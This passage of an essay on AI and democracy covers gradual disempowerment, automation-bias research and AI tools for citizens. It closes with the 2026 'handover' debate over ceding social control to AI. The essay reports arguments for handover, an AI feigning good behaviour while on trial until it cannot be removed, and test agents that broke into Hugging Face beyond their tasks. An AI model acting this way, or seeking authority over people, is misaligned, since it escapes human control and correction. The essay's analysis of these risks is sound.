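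*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes the same spiral in general terms. Institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck have good reason to remove it. People then lose the ability to judge, which makes it reasonable to remove more of it. Sahoo thinks citizens eventually become unable to challenge anything. The invented country hasn't reached that point. Reading 1,000 refused applications would take one person about three months, and any minister could order it. The carers lose because nobody thinks to check the refusals, and a newspaper or an opposition party could change that.

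### How often officials overrule machines

Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, expects this to happen in real offices. A recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. The official in charge seldom overrides it, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because he "has forgotten how". Sorota gives the example of the Dutch benefits system, where automated checks contributed to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. The scandal helped bring down the Dutch government in 2021.

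Sorota's essay doesn't measure how often officials defer to machines, but research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it properly, gives some idea. In Poland, for example, job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Sorota would predict this, although counsellors may also have agreed with many of the scores.

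*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that separated trust in machines from trust in advice generally. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. None of the experiments found automation bias, which would have led participants to follow the algorithm more often. In the second, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the benefits scandal had just made them wary.

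Evidence on whether people catch a computer's errors is also mixed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were more likely to override the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But in a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students in a simulated cockpit responded correctly to 97 percent of certain events without a computer aid, and to only 59 percent with one that failed to point those events out.

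So officials don't seem to trust a machine more than a human expert, and they can catch its mistakes when they have their own information about a case. The hotline staff had that information because they still took the calls, but the officials in the invented ministry had stopped reading files. These studies also measured single decisions or short periods, so they cannot show whether officials lose the ability to disagree with a machine after ten years of agreeing with it.

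### When AI is better at governing

*Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) considers AI that is better than most people at every mental task. Such AI would probably also be better at governing, which the paper defines as designing, implementing and enforcing rules. Schools, workplaces and government agencies would have a strong reason to use it. They would first ask it to carry out tasks, then to choose which tasks to carry out, and finally to set society's priorities. Lazar and Pascal compare this process to an absent-minded walk and say it would end democracy in any real sense, even if the AI were safe and did what people wanted.

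In Dahl's terms, the danger comes when AI moves from carrying out tasks to choosing them, because whoever chooses the tasks controls the agenda. Lazar and Pascal doubt that human supervision would prevent this. They say decades of experience with automation show that automating a task and relying on people to step in at critical moments is "a doomed project". The hotline study suggests that this is too sweeping, but their argument requires only the weaker claim that people often fail to use the controls they have.

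Democracies already delegate a great deal to central banks and courts and remain democracies. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains that this works because legislatures can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take their powers back. All three would be harder with an AI that understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood it. But voters can notice inflation without following a central bank's models, and they could judge an AI in the same way where its results were visible to everyone. This would be much harder where the damage fell on a small group, such as carers.

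### Collapse and concentration

The political philosopher Danielle Allen and the economist Glen Weyl worry less about delegation. In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (2024), they describe two dangers, which they call collapse and singularity.

Collapse means a democracy loses control of the basic systems it needs. Elections require the state to know who its citizens are and to count each of them once. Citizens also need some facts in common and enough privacy to organise against the government. AI can imitate faces and voices, forge documents, work out secrets from public information, and give everyone a different version of the news. Elections might still take place, but no one could be sure who had voted or what they had known.

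Allen and Weyl use "singularity" to mean the concentration of power in a few hands, whether those of engineers, companies, an authoritarian state or even a machine. They compare OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. They estimate that the two had about the same budget after inflation, but the Manhattan Project employed more than a thousand times as many people and had a single, limited goal. OpenAI had a few hundred employees when they made the comparison and has grown a great deal since.

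The obvious remedy for each danger makes the other worse. If governments try to prevent deception by restricting AI to a few supervised companies, those companies gain power. Giving everyone access to the most capable models spreads power more widely, but it also spreads the tools for forgery. Allen and Weyl note that dictatorships have an easier task, because concentrated power suits them and they need only avoid chaos. Their account also corrects *Gradual Disempowerment* on one point, since citizens could lose their influence even if their country kept every official and refused to delegate anything to AI.

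### How much influence citizens have now

All these arguments depend on citizens having influence to lose. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions how well institutions serve people today. If people already understand public affairs poorly, they may not notice when things get worse.

The best-known evidence that ordinary citizens have little influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they used to represent the economic elite. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups.

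Policy tended to follow middle-income opinion when Gilens and Page considered that opinion alone. But when they put it into one statistical model with elites and interest groups, its effect fell almost to zero, while the effects of the other two remained large. The government adopted about 18 percent of the policy changes that only a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45 percent of those that four-fifths supported.

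Critics reanalysed the data. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Omar Bashir, 2015) showed that the model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens by a wide margin. The rich and middle-income citizens usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group influenced the outcome. The model also explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53 percent of those and middle-income citizens on 47 percent.

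Gilens and Page reply that people who get what they want only because the rich also want it have no influence of their own. That is true, but the even split on the disputed proposals is hard to reconcile with an influence close to zero. The evidence suggests more strongly that middle-income Americans have some influence, though less than the affluent have. Nobody has measured it precisely.

If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary people get the policies they want mostly because the affluent want them too, and AI could end that agreement. The two groups may agree partly because they depend on the same economy, in which employers need healthy and educated workers. By the critics' figures, middle-income people lost to the rich on about 98 proposals, or between 5 and 6 percent of the total. Suppose automation drove their interests apart until they disagreed on half of all proposals. Even if the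 rich still won only 53 percent of the disputes, middle-income people would lose on more than a quarter of all proposals, without any change to election law.

### Whether people could take the decisions back

The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose power, but doubts that everyone would. He argues that when wages disappear, the income from AI will go to the people who own it. Presidents and heads of AI companies will have capable advisers to warn them if they are losing control, and will be few enough to coordinate. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what people intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that acts against people's intentions.

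This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it gives little reason to think democracy will thrive. A country where a few dozen people make every important decision isn't a thriving democracy, even if it holds regular elections. Ordinary citizens lose influence whether a government's AI serves the institution and its existing rules or obeys the president personally. In the first case, ministers may end up just signing what the AI produces. In the second, a republic could turn into one-man rule.

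Davidson's other main objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it has begun and AI can help them fix it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the means of correcting course may weaken over the same period. Formal power can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the king, who has no say in how the government spends them. But kings lost that say through a civil war, an execution and the overthrow of James II, which were all conspicuous events.

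So far, the real cases support Davidson's view. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the job-centre scoring system in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following year. The Dutch scandal brought down a government. Both systems were simple, though, and the judges, journalists and members of parliament who challenged them did not need AI to understand what had gone wrong. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that courts will not be able to control AI that acts on its own, because ideas such as intention and liability don't fit it. Even if he is right, a court can still order a ministry to stop using such AI.

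*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares AI with elected representatives, to whom citizens already delegate lawmaking. This delegation is compatible with democracy as long as citizens can understand, criticise and replace their representatives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost for good the means of revising what AI does. The invented country would fail the first test because its citizens don't understand the benefits rule, but they could still change it, so they would not count as permanently disempowered.

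Neither test establishes how much delegation is too much or how quickly a country might reach that point. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked in a comment for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the "key thresholds or tipping points" among the questions for future research. They suggest several things to measure, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how complex laws have become, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. Without such measurements, their argument is consistent with a decline that takes five years, one that takes a hundred, or one that stops halfway. That is still good reason to watch for the problem, but the argument is of little use for predicting when it will arrive.

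The same technology could also help citizens. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar. In the invented country, a carers' charity could have used its own AI to read every refusal in an afternoon and find the pattern. The charity would still have needed a legal right to see the files and a minister who was required to respond to its findings.

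## The view that democracy can work better with AI

Optimists argue that democracies fall short mainly because citizens and their representatives lack time, attention and expertise. They expect AI to make all three easier to come by, and so to strengthen citizens throughout public life.

A coastal town of 10,000 adults might have to decide whether to build a sea wall. If every adult spoke for three minutes at a public meeting, the meeting would last 500 hours. In practice a few dozen people speak, mostly those with free evenings and strong opinions. Everyone else relies on the councillors, who rely on an engineers' report that few of them can check. Most residents go unheard because the town has no way to listen to them all, not because anyone set out to exclude them. An AI system could read 10,000 written comments in minutes, group them by concern, and explain to a fisherman what the engineers'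 report means for his harbour.

### What AI might do for Dahl's criteria

The table below matches each of Dahl's criteria with the shortage that AI might relieve. The last row adds government's ability to carry out decisions, which thriving also requires. Many of the mechanisms appear in Schneier (2026), *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, or in Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*

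| Requirement | What limits it now | How AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Effective participation | Nobody can listen to everyone, and standing for office takes money and know-how | AI summarises thousands of opinions and helps newcomers run for office |
| Voting equality | Some people don't know their voting rights or how to use them | AI gives accurate answers about registration and voting |
| Enlightened understanding | Checking a claim takes hours and expertise | AI checks it quickly and explains the options in plain terms |
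| Control of the agenda | Legislators depend on lobbyists and officials to draft proposals | AI drafts proposals for anyone and draws attention to neglected issues |
| Inclusion | Language and paperwork keep some people out | AI translates and helps with forms |
| Ability to deliver | Courts and agencies have too few skilled staff | AI speeds up cases and makes enforcement more consistent |

AI can do least for voting equality and inclusion, which depend mainly on law. Residents who are legally barred from voting need new legislation, which AI cannot replace. The optimists' case is much stronger for participation and understanding, which are limited by how much time citizens have.

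### An agent for every citizen

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar want citizens to have AI *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks for someone and adjust their plans along the way. Lazar also wrote, with Pascal, the warning about drifting absent-mindedly into rule by machines. The two positions are compatible because he and Cuéllar have in mind a less independent kind of AI, which is expert at many tasks but still needs people to direct it.

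Such an agent could choose news that its owner would want on reflection, rather than news that keeps her scrolling. It could hide her online activity from companies and governments, warn her if a chatbot companion began to manipulate her, and help her respond to a lawsuit meant to intimidate her. Lazar and Cuéllar also hope that agents will make it easier for people to act together. In the seaside town, an agent might notice that the planned wall would send floodwater towards its owner's street, find forty neighbours with the same problem, and help them prepare a joint objection.

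Lazar and Cuéllar would leave some parts of politics to people. If the rest of a town hears from a minority only through the minority's AI representatives, the two groups still haven't dealt with each other. Arguing over what to do can also change what people want, but not if AI agents do the arguing for them. And a voting procedure has to be simple enough for the losers to see how they lost, or they have little reason to accept the result.

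In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) suggests that citizens' AI agents could check politicians' statements against the evidence and against their own earlier statements. Politicians who expected to be caught at once would have less reason to make dubious claims. Agents could also watch how politicians spend public money. Brazilian activists did something like this in 2016 with Rosie, a program that searches legislators' expense claims for suspicious items and publishes what it finds.

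Checking only works if someone acts on the result. Rosie can flag a restaurant bill, but it can't make a legislator repay the money or make voters care. If everyone uses the same few models, one company's mistake or bias could also affect most of the country's fact-checking at once.

A more general difficulty is that participation carries weight partly because it takes effort, which AI can reduce. The political scientist David Altman observes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Suppose the town must hold a vote on any proposal that 1,000 residents sign. Collecting the signatures now takes weeks, which shows that people care. If agents could collect them in an hour, the town might face a new vote every day, and residents would again have more to follow than they could manage. Raising the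 threshold to 4,000 would reduce the number of votes but also shut out groups with weaker agents.

### Citizens chosen by lot

Another approach is to have a few people study an issue in depth. If all 10,000 residents spent an hour studying the sea wall, it would take 10,000 hours in total and none of them would learn much. If 100 residents spent 40 hours each, it would take 4,000 hours and they could understand it well.

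In *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), Aviv Ovadya, who works on new democratic institutions, recommends making decisions through assemblies of people chosen by lot. Organisers select between 40 and 800 people, with everyone having a roughly equal chance of being chosen. They pay the members, arrange childcare, and provide briefings and access to experts. Trained facilitators help the members discuss the question and reach a decision. Governments have held hundreds of these assemblies, but they are slow and expensive. Ovadya expects AI to reduce the cost by translating between members, summarising evidence and doing some of the facilitators' work. It could also collect comments from the wider public for the members to consider.

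The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further and would put assemblies chosen by lot at the centre of government. She argues that elections favour people who are richer, better connected and more ambitious than most. She thinks an ordinary cross-section of citizens would make better decisions because it would bring more varied experience to a problem. If such assemblies replaced elections entirely, the country would no longer *survive* as a democracy in the sense used here, because citizens could not vote their rulers out. It might still meet most of Dahl's criteria.

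Choosing people by lot can miss small groups. If 3 percent of the town's residents use wheelchairs, a simple random draw of 40 people has about a 30 percent chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they have to know in advance which groups matter for the question.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises the deeper problem that everyone outside the assembly has to defer to the people inside it. A country with 50 million adults that filled an 800-seat assembly four times a year would need 192,000 members over sixty years. Even if nobody served twice, only about one adult in 260 would take part. Publicising the discussions, as Ovadya proposes, would let other citizens follow the reasoning but give them no say in the outcome. Many local assemblies would involve far more people, and cheaper facilitation would make them easier to hold.

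Whoever convenes an assembly can choose a harmless question or ignore the answer. Ovadya describes a partial solution from the German-speaking region of Belgium, where a small group chosen by lot decides which questions a larger group will discuss, giving citizens some control of the agenda. He also wants technology companies to let assemblies help set their rules, and suggests that AI companies could hold one every quarter to revise the principles their models follow. But a company can withdraw at any time. A pilot that Ovadya helped set up at Twitter stalled when the company changed hands in 2022.

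### Looking for agreement across groups

In their 2024 book *Plurality*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Glen Weyl use the title word to mean technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. One of their favourite examples is Polis, an online tool where people write short statements and vote on other people's, but cannot reply to them. The software groups participants who vote alike, then highlights statements that several groups support.

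A simple way to find such statements is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 700 inland residents and 300 seafront residents discuss the sea wall.

| Statement | Inland residents who agree | Seafront residents who agree | All who agree | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall and charge seafront owners for it | 95% | 10% | 69.5% | 0.095 |
| Publish a flood forecast for every street first | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

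A majority count puts the first statement on top, but multiplying the rates puts the second far ahead. People who want attention here get it by writing something both sides can accept, whereas on an ordinary social network they often get it by provoking the other side.

The second statement is easier to accept because it leaves more undecided. Once the forecasts are published, the town still has to decide who pays for the wall, and seafront and inland residents have opposite interests. Lazar and Cuéllar criticise designs that treat democracy mainly as a search for the position with the most support, because politics must also set fair terms between people who want incompatible things. Tools like Polis can usefully show residents how much they agree on before the difficult vote, but they can't replace it.

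### Better legislatures, courts and agencies

*Rewiring Democracy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) focuses more on existing institutions. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want AI to spread power rather than concentrate it. Legislatures often pass vague laws and leave the details to government agencies, partly because they lack the staff to write them. Schneier and Sanders expect AI to help legislators write more complex laws and defer less to the executive. Schneier adds that legislators would depend less on lobbyists, who now supply much of the expertise. Since the book came out, he and Sanders have written about projects such as Team Mirai, a digital democracy party in Japan, and Apertus, a publicly developed Swiss AI model.

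More detailed laws could have helped the carers in the invented country, whose parliament never defined "through no fault of their own". But more detail could also make laws harder for citizens to follow. If legislators use AI to write a 900-page housing act that can only be read with AI, elected politicians gain influence over officials, but voters understand less of the law. Lobbyists will also have AI, and can use it to offer legislators finished amendments to every page of the act.

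Schneier and Sanders also accept that governments could use AI to enforce industry rules or to neglect them. An agency could inspect every factory's records each night, or quietly set its system to overlook a favoured industry. They therefore want governments to regulate AI, resist harmful uses of it, reform democratic institutions, and adopt new tools.

### Whether institutions have time to adapt

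The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for hope in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly enough for people to shape them, though they don't claim that AI will repair democracy. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under their control and that institutions will influence what it does to society, not that its effects will be minor.

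They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both of these from adoption. For adoption, individuals have to learn to use the products, and organisations may have to change their rules and structures. Each stage can only move so fast, and a better model removes only some of the obstacles. A hospital that buys a more accurate diagnostic system still has to train its doctors, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes.

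The evidence Narayanan and Kapoor gave in 2025 was about how much people use AI rather than whether they have access to it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. In an American survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

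If this is right, the argument that automation will end democracy becomes much less urgent. Workers would keep their bargaining power for decades and could use it to spread ownership of the machines. This is a weaker answer to the fear of gradual disempowerment, because citizens can also lose influence slowly.

AI's abilities have grown quickly since then. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports the announcement and the computer checks that confirmed the proof. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why such news should not count against their theory, which predicts that AI will affect society slowly even if the technology advances rapidly. A proof does not by itself change how government works. Their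 defence is fair, but it means that only evidence about adoption can show whether they are right.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) treats this as a sign that AI may be slipping out of human control. The finding is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to dismiss because they conceded in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) defends their theory as correct "unless and until" something of that kind breaks the pattern.

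Their latest reply, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 10 November 2026), accepts that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly but argues that the speed of human and organisational change will still limit how fast society is transformed. On recursive self-improvement, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish tasks whose results are easy to check from open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This result is compatible with METR's finding, since AI can make researchers much faster before it can replace them. It also means the case for having decades depends on a limit that AI companies are working hard to remove.

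The dispute is about more than whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, which is what an anonymous blogger reduces it to in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026). A machine able to do a judge's work would still need a law allowing it to sit in court. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people and organisations set the pace of adoption, the average pace may matter less for democracy than the pace of a few organisations, such as an army or a president's office, which could adopt AI years before most hospitals do.

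Institutions can also waste the time they have. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Legislatures and election offices could be just as slow to adopt the tools that optimists recommend. Kapoor and colleagues now say institutions need serious reform, so they don't expect time alone to be enough.

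### Who benefits first

In 1984 the political theorist Langdon Winner criticised "computer romantics", who expected each advance in computing to fulfil its democratic promise at last. He thought more powerful technology serves powerful people first and best, and perhaps only them. His objection applies to all of these proposals, since campaigns, companies and governments can also buy AI, usually sooner and in larger amounts.

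Recent events give him some support. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 American elections. The companies could eventually have far more to spend. Lazar and Cuéllar note that Americans earn $12.5 trillion in wages and salaries each year, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had a combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If those five companies captured a sixth of the wages, their revenue would double. Lazar and Cuéllar doubt that self-government can work alongside private interests of that size.

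Their answer to Winner is that AI has so far developed in a fairly open way. Many companies can build capable models, prices are falling, and citizens may not need the very best model to defend themselves. Whether they need it depends on the task. Once a resident's agent is skilled enough to understand the engineers' report on the sea wall, a richer neighbour's better agent takes nothing away from her. But in a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign, a good agent may still lose to a better one. AI will therefore probably do more to inform citizens than to equalise their influence, unless rules limit what money can buy.

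Most of these proposals also assume that the AI works for the person using it. Page says that agents must serve each individual's interests, and that competition and transparency must keep AI companies from slanting what people learn. Lazar and Cuéllar want people to be able to switch easily between agents, since an agent that belongs to a large platform could supervise everything its user does online. They admit that a few companies came to dominate earlier digital markets, and that the same will probably happen with agents unless governments keep the market competitive. They also consider it more urgent to strengthen courts, parliaments, parties and public media than to build any new tool. Schneier likewise thinks the economic system around AI will mostly determine whether it supports or diminishes people's control over their lives. The optimists are therefore asking for political reforms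 that would be difficult even without AI, and those reforms need to happen before the companies that might lose from them become too powerful to regulate.

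## The view that people would be better governed by AI

While the optimists want AI to help citizens govern themselves, another group thinks citizens might be better off letting AI govern. Between October and December 2026, this idea became a public controversy in the AI industry under the name "handover". A handover is a lasting transfer of authority over society's direction from people to AI. It would be deliberate, unlike the gradual loss of influence.

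*Against Against Handover* (October 2026), by the essayist Scott Alexander, defends handing control to AI, and many critics respond to it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if humans suffer for it. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think *aligned* AI, which reliably pursues what is good for people, may serve those interests best if it is in control. Alexander finds this plausible.

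### The state as a provider of services

Alexander treats the state as a provider of services, which AI may come to supply like any others. Patients want a correct diagnosis and may not much care whether a doctor or a machine makes it. By the same reasoning, people want safe streets, fair courts and peace, and if AI provides these far better than ministers do, keeping ministers in charge means more crime, injustice and war. Ordinary citizens also seem to give up little, since each voter in a country of 50 million has one fifty-millionth of the say, and the carers lost their housing benefit even though they could vote.

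Alexander describes five forms of AI rule, and Parekh places them on a scale that starts with human rule today. Their names suggest how each would work. "Kemalist AI" recalls Turkey, where the army saw itself as guardian of the secular state Kemal Atatürk founded, and several times forced out elected governments. Such an AI would presumably let politicians govern and step in only if they threatened the constitution. "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI, suggests a single system at the head of government. A "Parliament of Angels" would divide power among many benevolent AIs. "Night Watchman" is an old term for a state that protects people from violence and fraud and leaves the rest to them, so this AI might prevent wars but stay out of schools and pensions.

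The fifth form is "God", which the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo believes Alexander favours. In a passage that Teslo (2026) quotes in *Handing over humanity*, he says that once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. People could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

These arrangements would affect democracy very differently. Democracy could survive under an AI president that voters could dismiss. A country with a Kemalist AI could also hold competitive elections, but the AI might decide which results to accept. A night watchman could leave parliaments in place, but if it controlled all the weapons, parliaments would exist only as long as it allowed. Under "God", citizens would decide only what the AI let them decide. Teslo considers the most concrete account of handover to be *AI 2040*,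 a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community.

According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the leading companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, and her figure is an impression from conversations rather than a survey. Some of the people she met were resigned to a handover to AI rather than in favour of it. One developer told her that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

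### Comfort, consent and trust

Teslo thinks that even after a successful handover, people would be kept comfortable but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean then, or how people would remain useful to one another. A defender of the handover could answer that most people have little say over their civilisation now and care more about their families and friends. But people who dislike a government today can organise against it, while after a handover they could only hope that the AI agreed with them.

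She also asks how most of humanity would consent. A small group of engineers and writers has done most of the discussing, but the AI would rule everyone, including people in countries with no AI industry. A referendum in one country couldn't give consent for its neighbours.

Her most practical objection is that it is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. One possibility is to put it in charge for a trial period. Suppose each year carries the same, independent chance of a disaster. After twenty years without one, the yearly risk could still be almost 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the risk was below 1 percent would take about 300 disaster-free years. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, a country would have only a 37 percent chance of getting through a century without a disaster.

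A trial would be even less informative if the AI knew that it was on trial, because an AI with bad intentions would have good reason to behave well until nobody could remove it. Researchers may find better evidence by studying how a system works internally, but developers currently can't reliably predict the behaviour of systems much weaker than the one Alexander imagines. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that agents can exceed their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither expected nor authorised.

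### What the opponents would do instead

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, opposes handover but thinks its other opponents have no good alternative. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI #197*, he writes that saying handover is not the plan "is not a plan". In Mowshowitz (2026), *Being Against Handoverism*, he says that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is unstable or involves something worse.

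Part of the instability comes from the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which organisations that wait for human approval lose to faster rivals. Mowshowitz quotes a similar observation from an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but organisations tend to end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal.

Some AI researchers do want people to stay in charge. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, rejects the idea that the industry has silently agreed to hand control to AI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has offered more of a plan. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, to prevent the misaligned ones from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. This would require capping the speed of AI progress, and Barak doesn't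 know a good way to set or enforce a cap. He also expects people to lose control quickly on the current path.

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, argues in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that people can keep control of their institutions. He first gave the essay as a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in the industry accept AI rule because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He replied that anyone who had heard five or ten years ago what AI could do by 2026 would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is a fair point about the speed of change, but it is little help in predicting where the change will end. Ball accepted that if companies run by AI began to beat human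 competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

Ball's earlier essay gives some idea of what he would build. He wants human institutions to keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they change in ways that would seem alien today. When an AI does something that could injure bystanders or damage their property, the action should be traceable to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. Most of all, he wants a balance of power in which no small group can dominate the rest. This would make a handover harder, but it wouldn't remove the pressure on each organisation to delegate.

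On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on those limits, and developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, points out that the limits are "evolving" and calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are none. He is right that a limit restrains nobody if it moves whenever a company is ready to pass it. Whether OpenAI's limits would restrain companies depends on who decides that the safeguards are good enough.

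### The dispute over Anthropic

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 25 November, cites unnamed sources who said that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should take over some of humanity's decisions. Rival executives had publicly defended human control without naming Anthropic, and Mills presents their remarks as a challenge to what some people see as the worldview of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The report's summary includes the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the phrase to a 2023 Anthropic slide, though Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval.

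Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

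Amodei distinguished government by AI, which he opposes, from AI that performs particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios's follow-up, lists his examples of such tasks as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thinks letting AI act more independently is clearly desirable in many such cases, but said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of those rivals, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, agreed with him.

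Some critics doubt Amodei's disavowal of AI handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the subject. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), the blogger Connor Williams argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. As evidence of this kind, Parekh mentions that Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AI "Minds" run a civilisation and look after its people, as the closest picture of a good future. Parekh also mentions that Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

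Mowshowitz, who does not support a handover, compared the denial with Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. He also thinks Axios's framing was uncharitable, since everyone who uses AI lets it make some decisions. The two sides' evidence can be reconciled, since someone can admire the society in a novel without wanting to abolish elections, and a chief executive who opposes AI government can have colleagues who expect it. The public evidence shows that some people at Anthropic accept or expect a handover, but not that the company has made it a goal.

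Amodei's distinction is clearest for cars and cancer drugs, and harder to apply inside a ministry. When the invented country's AI decided what "through no fault of their own" meant, it was making policy as well as performing a task. A company could therefore sincerely oppose government by AI and still sell a product that ends up making policy.

### What the public wants

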